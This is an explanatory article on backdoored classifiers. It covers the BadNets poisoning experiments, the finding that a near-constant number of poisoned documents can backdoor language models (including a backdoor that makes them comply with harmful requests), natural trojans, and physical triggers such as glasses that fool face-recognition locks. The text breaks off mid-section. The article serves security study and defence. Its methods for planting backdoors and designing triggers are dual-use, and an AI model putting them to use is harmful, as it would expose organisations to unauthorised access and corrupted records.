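# Security harms of backdoored classifiers: unauthorised access, corrupted data and loss of trust in organisations

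## What a backdoored classifier is

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. For example, it might label a photograph "employee 12", a file "malicious" or an insurance claim "storm damage". A backdoored classifier works properly unless an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, in which case it gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. The backdoor, which some researchers call a Trojan, is the hidden rule that links the trigger to that answer. Work on such models began in 2017 with image recognition and has since spread to malware detection, audio and language models.

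### From a label to a decision

A classifier's label has an effect only when something acts on it. For example, an office might have a camera at the staff entrance that photographs whoever is standing there. The classifier turns the photograph into a list of scores, one for each member of staff, and the highest score is for employee 12. A second program then looks up employee 12 in a table of permissions, releases the lock and logs that employee 12 came in at 07:58.

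Nobody looked at the photograph, so the lock and the log both relied on the label alone to identify the person at the door. Similarly, a mail server may quarantine a file because a scanner labelled it malicious, or an insurer's software may use a label to decide which department receives a claim. The damage from a wrong label depends almost entirely on what the organisation has connected to the classifier.

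### The definition

Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an input and *y* for its correct label, so that *f(x)* is the label the classifier gives. The attacker adds two things. One is a trigger function *T*, which takes an input and returns the same input with the trigger in it. The other is a target label *t*, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. In this notation, which roughly follows Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a backdoored classifier satisfies two conditions:

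- *f(x) = y* for most clean inputs, about as many as an honest model would get right
- *f(T(x)) = t* with high probability, whatever the correct label of *x*

At the office door, *x* is a photograph of a stranger, *T(x)* shows the same stranger wearing a particular pair of glasses, and *t* is "employee 12". Abbasi and colleagues also describe triggers that aren't objects, such as faint patterns spread across a whole picture or slight warping of the image, and attacks that generate a different trigger for every input.

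Each condition has its own measure:

- Clean accuracy = Pr[*f(x) = y*], the share of inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly
- Attack success rate = Pr[*f(T(x)) = t*], the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label

The attacker wants both clean accuracy and the attack success rate to be high. If clean accuracy is poor, the buyer rejects the model, or staff complain that they keep getting locked out, and the backdoor never gets used. If the attack success rate is poor, the stranger in the glasses stays outside and may attract attention. The success rate an attacker needs depends on the job. Someone with one chance at a guarded door needs a rate close to 100%, while someone who can send ten thousand files past a scanner needs only a much lower one.

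The second formula can overstate how well a backdoor works. With ten equally common labels, a model that ignored the trigger would still score about 10%, because a tenth of the test inputs belong to the target label anyway. Experimenters can avoid this by counting only inputs whose correct label is not the target label.

### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the first attack of this kind. It describes a customer who lacks the computing power to train a model and pays someone else to do it. The customer sends the design and the training data, and accepts the finished model if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches an agreed level. Those images are clean, so the test cannot reveal a rule that is activated only by images containing the trigger.

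They planted the rule by poisoning, which means tampering with the training data. They copied some of the training pictures, pasted a trigger onto the copies, changed the copies' labels to the ones they wanted, and trained the model as usual. Training adjusts a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, until its answers fit the labelled examples. If every picture with a yellow square is labelled "speed limit", the weights come to encode that association along with the legitimate ones.

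Gu and colleagues first tested the backdoor on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the classifier failed to give the false label to at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They acknowledged that a backdoored digit classifier poses little threat, and next tested the attack on road signs.

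One experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The backdoor was meant to make the classifier label a stop sign with a trigger on it as a speed limit sign.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
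|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The backdoored models are hard to distinguish from the clean one by average accuracy, which is the figure a customer would probably check. The third column shows a clearer difference, with the bomb model losing 12 points on speed-limit signs. A customer who compared its results with a clean model's, class by class, might have questioned that drop.

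The experimenters then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. That is one sign in one photograph, so it gives no success rate. It does show that a trigger pasted in by software during training can work as a piece of paper in the street. (They took the note down afterwards.)

They also looked inside a road-sign model that they had trained to give triggered signs a random wrong label. Three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer, one of the layers that pick out visual features, became active only when the trigger was in the picture. These groups served as the backdoor's trigger detector and were built from the same parts as the rest of the network. In the same year, Xinyun Chen and colleagues independently poisoned face-recognition models, with glasses among their triggers.

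### Ways in

Poisoning is the best-studied route, but anyone who can touch the data, the model or the software around it has an opening.

- **Poisoned data.** The attacker slips altered examples into data that the developer collects from outside. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describe one way to do it: large public datasets sit scattered over many web domains, some of those domains expire, and an attacker can buy one and serve whatever content they like.
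- **A tampered pretrained model.** Many developers download a finished model and adapt it to their own task, a step known as fine-tuning. If the download contains a backdoor, the adapted model may inherit it.
- **An outsourced trainer.** This is the BadNets scenario, and it gives the attacker the most freedom, since the trainer can change the data, the training settings or the weights directly.
- **An insider.** Employees already have the access that outsiders must break in to get. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code, though they mention no trigger in that case.
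- **Altered weights.** An attacker can edit the stored model after training, or corrupt it in the memory of the machine that runs it. Abbasi and colleagues cite an attack from 2025 in which changing a single bit was enough.
- **Altered software.** Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, list attackers who modify the source code of the learning algorithm or a third-party library it uses. A compiler, which translates a finished model into instructions for a particular chip, is one more program in that chain, and in principle it offers the same opening.

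A backdoor in a pretrained model can persist after the model is adapted to a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US sign model on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model adapted from one without a backdoor. With the trigger present, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the comparison model. The backdoor still had a weak effect, causing more mistakes but no longer producing a chosen label. When they multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before handing the model over, accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1%, and clean accuracy fell to 68.3%.

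Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor attack requires control over inputs when the classifier is used, as well as over training, so someone still has to come to the door wearing the glasses.

### How much poison it takes

For years researchers measured the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training data. In the digit experiment the attack still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the set. Large language models seemed safer by this measure, because they train on so much text that supplying even a far smaller share would be impractical.

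Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents, whatever their share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began as an ordinary passage, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred randomly chosen tokens, the word fragments that such models process. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

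The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The experimenters measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They treated a rise of 50 after the trigger as visible breakdown, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that text, the share assumed in earlier work, would have had to plant roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

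Making a model produce gibberish is much cruder than making it give a carefully chosen false label, but the same pattern held for two subtler backdoors. One switched a model's output from English to German. The other, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and its success depended on the number of poisoned examples even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier result that is the closest to classification, in which about 100 poisoned examples made a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Since organisations can use language models as classifiers, for instance to sort text by sentiment, it seems reasonable to expect that a small number of poisoned examples would be enough there too, but that is an extrapolation.

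There is also a large gap in the evidence. Souly and colleagues showed that planting a backdoor in the first stage of training takes little effort, but they did not test whether it survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the English-to-German backdoor.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security traditionally sorts harm by three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. US federal law defines them, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted them in 2004 in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information, so its loss is unauthorised disclosure. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction",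 in the statutory wording quoted in NIST's glossary. The 2004 standard, as quoted in InterPARES Trust's terminology database, defines a loss of availability as a disruption of access to information or of its use.

Machine-learning security borrowed these words but gave "integrity" a different meaning. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a model produce the predictions an adversary wants, and they classify backdoor poisoning as one. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) defines it slightly differently, as malicious activity that evades detection while the system otherwise runs normally. Both definitions concern a model's behaviour, whereas NIST's *data integrity* entry describes a property of data, namely that nobody has altered it in an unauthorised manner in storage, in processing or in transit.

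If a dishonest trainer delivers a backdoored model, the file reaches the customer exactly as the trainer created it, so a checksum, the usual test for tampering, will match. The model has perfect data integrity by the narrow definition, but it is an integrity attack in the machine-learning sense from the day it goes into use.

When the stranger in the glasses gets through the office door, the organisation has suffered unauthorised access. This usually threatens confidentiality first, because the intruder can now read what is inside. The intruder can also change files or switch machines off, so integrity and availability are at risk too. A malicious file that a backdoored scanner lets through poses the same risks.

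The log now contains a false entry saying that employee 12 came in at 07:58. The proper program wrote that entry in the normal way and nobody has changed it since, so the record is sound under the narrow definition of integrity. NIST also lists a broader sense of integrity that includes the accuracy of data, and the record is corrupt in that sense. The broader sense is more useful here because people consult the log to find out who came in.

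Availability is a smaller concern, because a backdoored classifier normally keeps giving answers. The gibberish backdoor does affect availability, since a user whose text contains the trigger gets no usable answer. An organisation may also lose the service of a classifier later if it finds the backdoor and has to shut the model down.

Loss of trust, which is not one of the three properties, concerns what employees, customers and auditors are willing to believe about the organisation once they learn that the classifier had a backdoor. It can follow even if nobody ever used the trigger, because the log would look the same either way.

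## How a backdoor differs from ordinary misclassification

A backdoor differs from ordinary misclassification in which inputs get the wrong label and in whether someone chose those inputs. Counting errors is a poor way to tell a backdoored classifier from an ordinary one, because every classifier mislabels some inputs. The backdoored road-sign models in BadNets made about as many errors on clean signs as the model without a backdoor.

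### Where the errors fall

An ordinary error by a face classifier at an office door is unplanned and can affect anyone who turns up. For example, the classifier may confuse two colleagues who look alike, or fail to recognise someone in a hood on a dark morning. A backdoor lets an attacker choose who is misclassified, at which door and on which day.

Ordinary errors cluster in conditions that a model handles badly, such as poor light or odd camera angles. Those conditions usually turn up in test data too, so an organisation can find them and work around them. A backdoor's errors appear only with the trigger, such as a sticker. Even a tester who happened to use the right sticker might see nothing unusual, because some triggers work only under certain conditions. Reese and colleagues' final report on TrojAI, a US intelligence programme, describes how it trained models with triggers that worked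 on only one class of image, in only one position or in only one colour. The programme also put the trigger on images of other classes and kept their correct labels, so that the models learned to ignore it there.

An ordinary misclassification may not recur. A face classifier that mistakes a stranger for an employee on Monday may not do so on Tuesday, when the light is different. Attackers design backdoor triggers to cause the same error every time, although they don't always succeed. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that attacks with a fixed trigger can fail when the trigger in the test images doesn't match the one in the training images. For example, if the trigger is a pair of glasses, an attacker who wears them crooked may be refused entry.

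The errors also differ in direction. Ordinary errors mostly occur between labels that resemble each other, and a designer can often choose which way they lean. For example, raising the score that the lock requires for a match keeps out more strangers but also locks out more staff. The designer has no such choice with a backdoor, because its errors go to the target label, which the attacker picked to open the door.

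An organisation can also have a person review cases where the classifier's confidence is low. This catches some ordinary errors, since confidence is often low when an input is unclear, but it's weaker against a backdoor, which can give a false label with high confidence (95% for the stop sign with the real Post-it on it). *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence called STRIP, which lays other pictures over an input and checks whether the label changes. A clean input's label tends to change, while an input with a planted trigger tends to keep the same one. This is only a tendency, and clean models can also give wrong labels with high confidence.

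Suppose a door opens only if two classifiers both accept the person. If each wrongly accepts 1% of strangers and their errors are independent, both accept the same stranger about once in 10,000 tries. Models that share training data don't fail independently, so they both accept a stranger more often than that. A shared backdoor removes most of the benefit of the second classifier. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks, a single trigger can work on different models trained on the same poisoned data. If a trigger fools each of two models 90% of the time, it must fool both at least 80% of the time. The second classifier is a real safeguard only if it is trained on different data by a different supplier.

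### The two expected losses

Over some period, say a year, the expected loss from ordinary errors is

*N · e · c*

where *N* is the number of inputs, *e* is the error rate and *c* is the average cost of an error. The expected loss from a backdoor is

*k · s · c∗*

where *k* is the number of triggered inputs the attacker submits, *s* is the attack success rate and *c∗* is the cost of the case the attacker picks.

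A face-recognition lock with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 wrongly accepts, on average, one in every 100,000 comparisons between different people. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the first success takes an average of 1/*p* tries. A stranger would therefore need an average of 100,000 tries to get in, while someone with a trigger that works 90% of the time would need about 1.1.

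| | Strangers without the trigger | Holder of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entry per try | 0.00001 | 0.9 |
| Average tries before entry | 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Tries in this example | 1,000 | 10 |
| Expected wrongful entries | 0.01 | 9 |

Clean accuracy is the same with or without those nine entries, because it counts only inputs without the trigger.

The stranger's figures depend on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that tries are independent. One person's face gets much the same score each time, so the 100,000 tries would have to come from a great many different strangers. The second is that each try involves only one comparison, as when the visitor first presents employee 12's card. A camera that compares each face with all 500 members of staff has 500 chances to make a mistake, so a stranger would get in as somebody about once in 200 tries. The trigger holder still gets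 in far more often than that, and also chooses whose name goes in the log.

The gap is even wider when measured in money. Suppose an average wrongful entry costs $2,000, because most strangers who get in are lost or curious, while the attacker is after something worth $50,000 per visit. The expected loss is then $20 from the 1,000 strangers and $450,000 from the ten triggered tries.

That comparison assumes the lock has a backdoor. Before anyone knows whether it does, the second loss should be multiplied by the probability that a backdoor exists and that someone will use it. At 1 in 1,000, the $450,000 becomes an expected loss of $450, which is still more than $20. For many organisations, though, ordinary error is probably the larger cost. If a mail scanner handles 10 million files a year and mislabels 0.1% of them, at $5 per mistake, its errors cost $50,000 a year with no attacker involved.

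An organisation can forecast the harm from ordinary misclassification more easily than the harm from a backdoor. For ordinary misclassification, it can use tests and past records to estimate the number of inputs, the error rate and the average harm per error. For a backdoor, the attacker decides how many triggered inputs to send and how much harm each successful one causes, and nobody can measure how often the attack succeeds without the trigger.

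### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. It has much in common with a triggered input, since in both cases the attacker chooses when to cause the error and often which false label results. Reese and colleagues say the two behave very similarly. TrojAI's model builders trained their models to resist adversarial examples, partly so that the planted triggers would stand out from them.

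The main difference is when the attacker does the work. An attacker who plants a backdoor does it during training, and can afterwards add the same trigger to almost any input. Someone making an adversarial example has to work with the finished model and find a change to the input that fools it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* acknowledges that such changes can sometimes work on many inputs or on other models, but rates these versions as less effective than a backdoor trigger.

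In face recognition, *SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) searches for patches that cause a model to take one person for another. The program sends the model a picture of the attacker wearing a patch, reads back the numbers with which the model summarises the face, adjusts the patch to bring those numbers closer to the target's, and repeats. The researchers criticised earlier impersonation methods for low success rates, for using too many queries and for often requiring access to the model's internals. Their method needed about 40% fewer queries than the best earlier one. Each patch is still made for one attacker and one target, and they placed the patches on the faces digitally.

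Getting such a pattern to work on a real face takes more effort. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) reports that recent physical attacks often need fabrication and equipment, or optimisation for a specific identity. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes attacking unknown commercial systems without being able to query them first as a central challenge. However, it also reports that 3D-printed patches worn on the face got past four commercial services for detecting fake faces, two mobile systems and two access-control systems.

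Some adversarial patterns are reusable too. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 queries to one model to design a grey forehead patch that also worked against a model they had never queried. The patch stops a system from recognising its wearer, which would help someone avoid a watchlist but wouldn't open employee 12's door.

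### Does an attacker need a backdoor?

An attacker who can already fool a clean model seems to have little reason to plant a backdoor. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) similarly argues that adversarial-example research at the time focused too much on tiny changes to images, when a real attacker would take the easiest route. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A good prosthetic disguise would work better than strange glasses for passing a guarded checkpoint, because it also fools the guard. Attackers can also look for inputs that the model already misclassifies and use them unaltered.

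The argument also applies to backdoors, and it's often right for a single intrusion. An intruder who needs to get through one door once, and who has no access to the model's training, would probably do better to use someone else's badge than to try to plant a backdoor.

A backdoor is more attractive to an attacker who wants reliability. Someone who trained the model can test the trigger privately until it works nearly every time, whereas an outsider with an adversarial patch may not learn whether it works until they try to get in. Once the backdoor is planted, each input also takes much less effort. If planting a backdoor takes 50 days' work and making a patch for one person takes a day, the backdoor takes less work for a group that wants to get more than 50 people in. Other people can also use the backdoor without any skill. The attacker can lend or sell the glasses that act as the trigger,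 and if the trigger works regardless of the correct label, they will work for anyone who wears them.

Whether a backdoor is worth planting depends on how often the attacker expects to use it and whether the clean model already has an equally good trigger, as some clean models do.

### Natural trojans

A natural trojan is a trigger-like weakness that a model learns by itself from its training data. Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models and searched them for such weaknesses. Their program started with an arbitrary change to the input and adjusted it to send as many sample inputs as possible to a chosen wrong label, while penalising changes that were too large. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same type.

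Researchers found 315 natural trojans, with at least one in every model. In 20 models that sort small pictures into ten classes, the best patches had an average success rate of 88%. In a larger image classifier, one patch of about 22 by 22 pixels caused 94% of 50,000 test images to receive the same label. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed how another model classified 90% of the test reviews.

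The triggers also carried over between models. Tao and colleagues designed four of them using three models and tried them on five others trained on the same data. Most worked more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the weaknesses came largely from the data. It also means that two classifiers without backdoors can fail on the same trigger if they were trained on the same images.

Everyday objects can act much like backdoor triggers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a standard image classifier label it "tennis ball", and they cite an earlier finding that antlers make another classifier more likely to answer "deer". They then planted a backdoor that looked just as natural, by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats and keeping the correct label, "cat". The resulting model was more likely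 to answer "cat" when a picture contained a hat. Khaddaj and colleagues concluded that nobody can separate triggers from ordinary features without making some assumption about the data or the attack.

Natural trojans came up in TrojAI because they seemed a likely cause of false alarms, where detectors built to find backdoored models flagged clean ones. Reese and colleagues looked at the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged. In nine of the twelve rounds of testing they examined, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The flagged models tended to have heavier training against adversarial examples, and in one round half of them had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews. A false alarm doesn't prove that a model has a weakness, and Reese and colleagues treated these models only as candidates for natural trojans.

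They then tested for the weakness directly, using road-sign classifiers from one of the rounds. They designed patches in three sizes for both clean and backdoored models, placed them either on the sign or in the background, and repeated each attack from five random starting points. Large patches often worked on both kinds of model, partly because a big enough patch acts as the main sign in the picture. Small patches on the sign gave the fairest comparison because they matched the form of the planted triggers.

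On the backdoored models, some of these small patches succeeded more than 80% of the time, but many of these reproduced the planted trigger. Once Reese and colleagues excluded those, clean and backdoored models gave similar results. No remaining small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time. Success also depended on the pattern, as small patches that contained random noise or showed an unfamiliar sign almost always had success rates below 10%. They concluded that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack", but warned that the natural ones could still be a concern.

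The TrojAI results look less alarming than those from Tao and colleagues, probably partly because the set-ups differed. TrojAI's models were trained against adversarial examples, and its patches had to work in simulated rain and fog. Tao and colleagues reported the best trigger they found for each model, mostly on clean, tiny pictures. A natural trojan may therefore be nearly as effective as a planted one in an unprotected model, but noticeably less effective in a hardened one.

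In a third TrojAI study, Reese and colleagues looked for weaknesses without designing any patches. They give the example of a model that has learned to associate playing fields with schools. An army could, in principle, build a football pitch on a base so that the model labels the base a school. To look for such associations, they trained a classifier on more than a million satellite images of about 60 types of site and compared its error rates under different conditions. For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed sharply from the rate at other times. But they tried many time windows and reported the one with the strongest result, which exaggerates the effect. They also didn't test whether anyone could exploit it.

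TrojAI provides even less evidence about natural trojans in language models. Reese and colleagues define these as harmful behaviour arising from patterns in untampered training data, but they tested models with planted triggers and found that those models gave unusual weight to the trigger word. How common natural trojans are in language models remains an open question.

### Exploiting a bias that is already there

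Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, assume an attacker who can't tamper with the training or see inside the model, and can only submit inputs and read the answers. The attacker lays a mask of colour and brightness changes over each picture, then gives the model's labels a new meaning. A genetic search finds the mask by repeatedly keeping the masks that work best, altering and combining them, and testing the results.

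They first made a classifier for handwritten digits tell the letters A and B apart, counting the output "4" as A and "8" as B. It was right 96% of the time on letters held back from the search. They then used FalconsAI, a filter that flags sexual or violent images, to sort photographs of faces. The best mask distinguished black from white faces with 86% accuracy. Accuracy was about 65% for age (25 and under, or over 25) and for gender, compared with 50% for guessing.

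Each search took about five hours on a desktop computer and could require up to 26 million queries. At ten queries a second, that would take a month, so a service that limits queries should be much harder to attack this way. Cerreta and Costa suggest such limits but didn't test them. They tested blurring, recompressing, shifting and brightening the pictures, and none of these lowered accuracy by more than about two percentage points. The attack may also need access to the model's internals, because the search concentrates on the parts of the picture that most affect the label, and the method they cite for finding those parts normally requires such access.

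Cerreta and Costa call this a backdoor, but it differs from the glasses at the office door. Their mask makes a model do a second job for the attacker, such as sorting people by ethnicity, at someone else's expense. It doesn't make the filter give its owner a false label chosen by the attacker, so no forbidden image gets through as a result. The harm is misuse of the service and of what the model has learned about people, rather than a false decision.

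### Intent or effect?

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor purely by its effect. They require high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, and add only that a person looking at the changed input must still see what was there before. A weakness can meet this definition whether or not anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues prefer to call unplanted weaknesses "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model.

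For judging the damage from a single triggered input, a weakness's effect seems a better test than its origin. If a classifier lets a stranger into a building, the files inside are equally exposed whether the weakness came from a dishonest trainer or an unlucky set of training photographs. Some repairs also work on both kinds of weakness. Tao and colleagues retrained one model on patches designed to fool it, which cut the success rate of such patches from 95% to 27% and lowered the model's accuracy on clean inputs by two percentage points.

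Intent matters more for judging how likely damage is. With a planted backdoor, at least one person knows the trigger and has put some effort into being able to use it. A natural trojan may sit in a model for years without anyone finding it, and during that time *k* and the loss are both zero. It is no longer safer in this way once someone publishes or sells the trigger.

Intent also affects what an organisation has to do afterwards. After finding a natural trojan, it needs better data and a hardened model. If someone planted the trojan, the organisation also has to find out who did it and what else they touched, and the public may react differently to sabotage than to a mistake. Someone who sees only the wrong label can easily take an attack for a harmless fault.

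## Unauthorised access through face and voice recognition

At a door with face recognition, the intruder wears the trigger in front of the camera. At a telephone bank that recognises voices, the intruder plays it down the phone. Once the classifier has mistaken the intruder for an authorised user, the rest of the system works as designed and grants access.

The intruder gets the target's access rights because the system attaches permissions to the identity it recognises. An attacker will therefore want a target with wide access. That access can change after the backdoor is planted. If employee 12 moves to a more senior job, the same glasses will let the intruder through more doors, but they will stop working if employee 12 leaves and the company closes the account.

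### Glasses as a key

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied an attacker who knows neither the model's design nor its training data and can only slip a few pictures into that data. They had in mind an insider at a company that trains its own face-based badge system, where one dishonest member of the team that collects the photographs could carry out the attack alone.

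The experiment used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, divided between training, making poisoned examples and testing. For each frame, the model picked one of the 1,283 names. An answer counted as a match only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, since security systems often require a minimum level of confidence.

The attack that needed the least poisoned data used a single photograph as the trigger. The attacker made five copies of it with slight random changes to the pixels, labelled them with another person's name and added them to the training data. In all ten repeats of the experiment, the model gave that name to the original photograph and to all 20 new noisy copies. Its accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without the poisoned data. But random noise changes an image much less than a new pose or different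 lighting does, so this result doesn't show that the person in the photograph could gain access by standing in front of a camera.

Glasses are more useful to an attacker because anyone can wear them, but they require more poisoned pictures. Chen and colleagues added purple sunglasses to 57 pictures of faces and labelled them all with the target's name, which produced an attack success rate of about 90%. Fully visible glasses could also activate the backdoor when those in the poisoned pictures were very faint. With faint purple sunglasses, 57 pictures were again enough for a rate above 90%, but the same number with large black-framed glasses gave only 7%. The team needed 577 pictures to get every style above 90%.

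Fifty-seven pictures are only about one in 10,000 of the whole collection, but they are all filed under one name. The average person had fewer than 500 pictures, so the poisoned ones would make up roughly a tenth of the target's folder. Even with faint glasses, the faces still belong to other people, and anyone who opened the folder would probably notice.

The experimenters then tried real glasses. They photographed five friends wearing sunglasses and reading glasses, from five angles with each pair, for a total of 50 photographs. To test one friend, they poisoned the training data with the other four friends' 20 photographs in the same glasses, plus some pictures with the glasses pasted on. With 40 poisoned pictures in total, the sunglasses triggered the backdoor in every photograph of two friends. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned pictures.

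The reading glasses worked less often, but with 80 poisoned pictures they worked from at least one angle for everybody. An intruder at an unguarded door could turn their head until the lock opened, unless the system limited the number of tries. Each of these rates is based on only five photographs, so it can only be a multiple of 20%.

### What makes a good trigger

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger test with real objects. The team took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven cheap accessories. They used these to adapt three ready-made face models, with poisoned pictures making up 25% of the training data. Each figure below is an average over ten runs, each with a different volunteer as the target.

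| Trigger | Attack success (VGG16) | Attack success (DenseNet) | Attack success (ResNet50) | Lowest clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
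| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% |

Models without a backdoor scored 99% to 100% on clean pictures. Wenger and colleagues call the backdoor's effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is fair for the sunglasses but understates the effect of the dots and tattoos. Employees would soon complain if a door's recognition system misidentified one in ten of them.

Earrings failed as triggers because of where people wear them. Tattoos of about the same size worked well, so size wasn't the problem. Wenger and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most affected the model's answer and found that these were mostly on the face, even when the person wore earrings. When they used software to move the earrings onto the face, the success rate rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face cut their success rate from 99% to 81%. An attacker therefore has to put the trigger in the middle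 of the face, where a guard would look.

Poisoning a quarter of the training data would be hard for an attacker. In a second experiment, Wenger and colleagues added their ten volunteers to a set of 65 public figures, poisoned only a quarter of the volunteers' pictures and chose a public figure as the target. Sunglasses still activated the backdoor 100% of the time, but the success rate fell to 85% for dots and 68% for tape. Real sunglasses and bandanas also activated backdoors that the experimenters had planted using pasted-on ones. Chen and colleagues had needed to include some real photographs, perhaps because they used far less poisoned data.

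An intruder may not be able to wear a trigger such as glasses, since border officers can ask travellers to take them off. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) therefore used facial expressions as triggers, including a smile and raised eyebrows. They trained the model on expressionless faces and labelled pictures of people making the chosen expression with the target's name. The attack suits a passport gate, where people usually keep a straight face, but at an office door, employees who smiled would set off the backdoor by accident.

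Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face!*, used lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many digital cameras record a picture line by line, so the flicker shows up as coloured stripes. If an employee registers under such a lamp, the stripes become part of the stored picture, and an intruder under a similar lamp may later pass as that employee. With three tries allowed, this worked up to 88% of the time in simulation and up to 40% with real lamps and phones. In one version, the attacker corrupts only the stored picture and leaves the model unchanged.

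An organisation that suspects a backdoor will find it hard to identify the trigger because so many objects could serve as one. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, trained 50 backdoored models, each with a different accessory as its trigger, such as a hat, a bow tie or a fake moustache. Their program first computes a rough pattern that pushes a model towards the target label. It then searches a collection of accessories for those that most resemble the pattern, and tests them on the model. For 74% of the models, the program's top five candidates included an object of the right type and colour. A brute-force search, which pasted each object onto faces in many positions and sizes, did so for 56%.

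When the trigger combined two objects, such as a hat and a bow tie, those figures fell to 20% and 0%. The program also wrongly flagged half of the clean models at the threshold that Raj and colleagues report.

The search also showed that a backdoor may have more than one trigger. None of the accessories in the collection was the one used to plant the backdoor, yet for 92% of the models the program found one that worked more than 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the wrong glasses never worked. They tried only a few wrong pairs, while Raj and colleagues were looking for the best substitute, so both results can be right. A visitor to an organisation might therefore set off a backdoor by chance, or a second intruder with a copy of the model might find another trigger.

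### Picking a name or comparing faces

Most of the models so far pick a name from a fixed list. That would be awkward for an employer, who would have to retrain the model for every new recruit. Modern systems usually turn each face into a template instead, a list of perhaps 512 numbers that works like a direction in space. Pictures of the same person give similar directions, and pictures of different people give very different ones. When someone enrols, the system stores their template. Later it makes a fresh template *e₁* from the camera, compares it with the stored one *e₂*, and accepts the match if

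*d(e₁, e₂) ≤ δ*

where *d* is the distance between the two and *δ* is a threshold that the operator sets.

Verification compares the visitor with one template, that of the person the visitor claims to be. Passport gates, telephone banking and doors that require a card first work this way. Identification compares the visitor with everyone enrolled, as when staff walk up to a door without a card. In verification the model in effect has two labels, "same person" and "different people", so an attacker wants it to output "same person" when the correct label is "different people".

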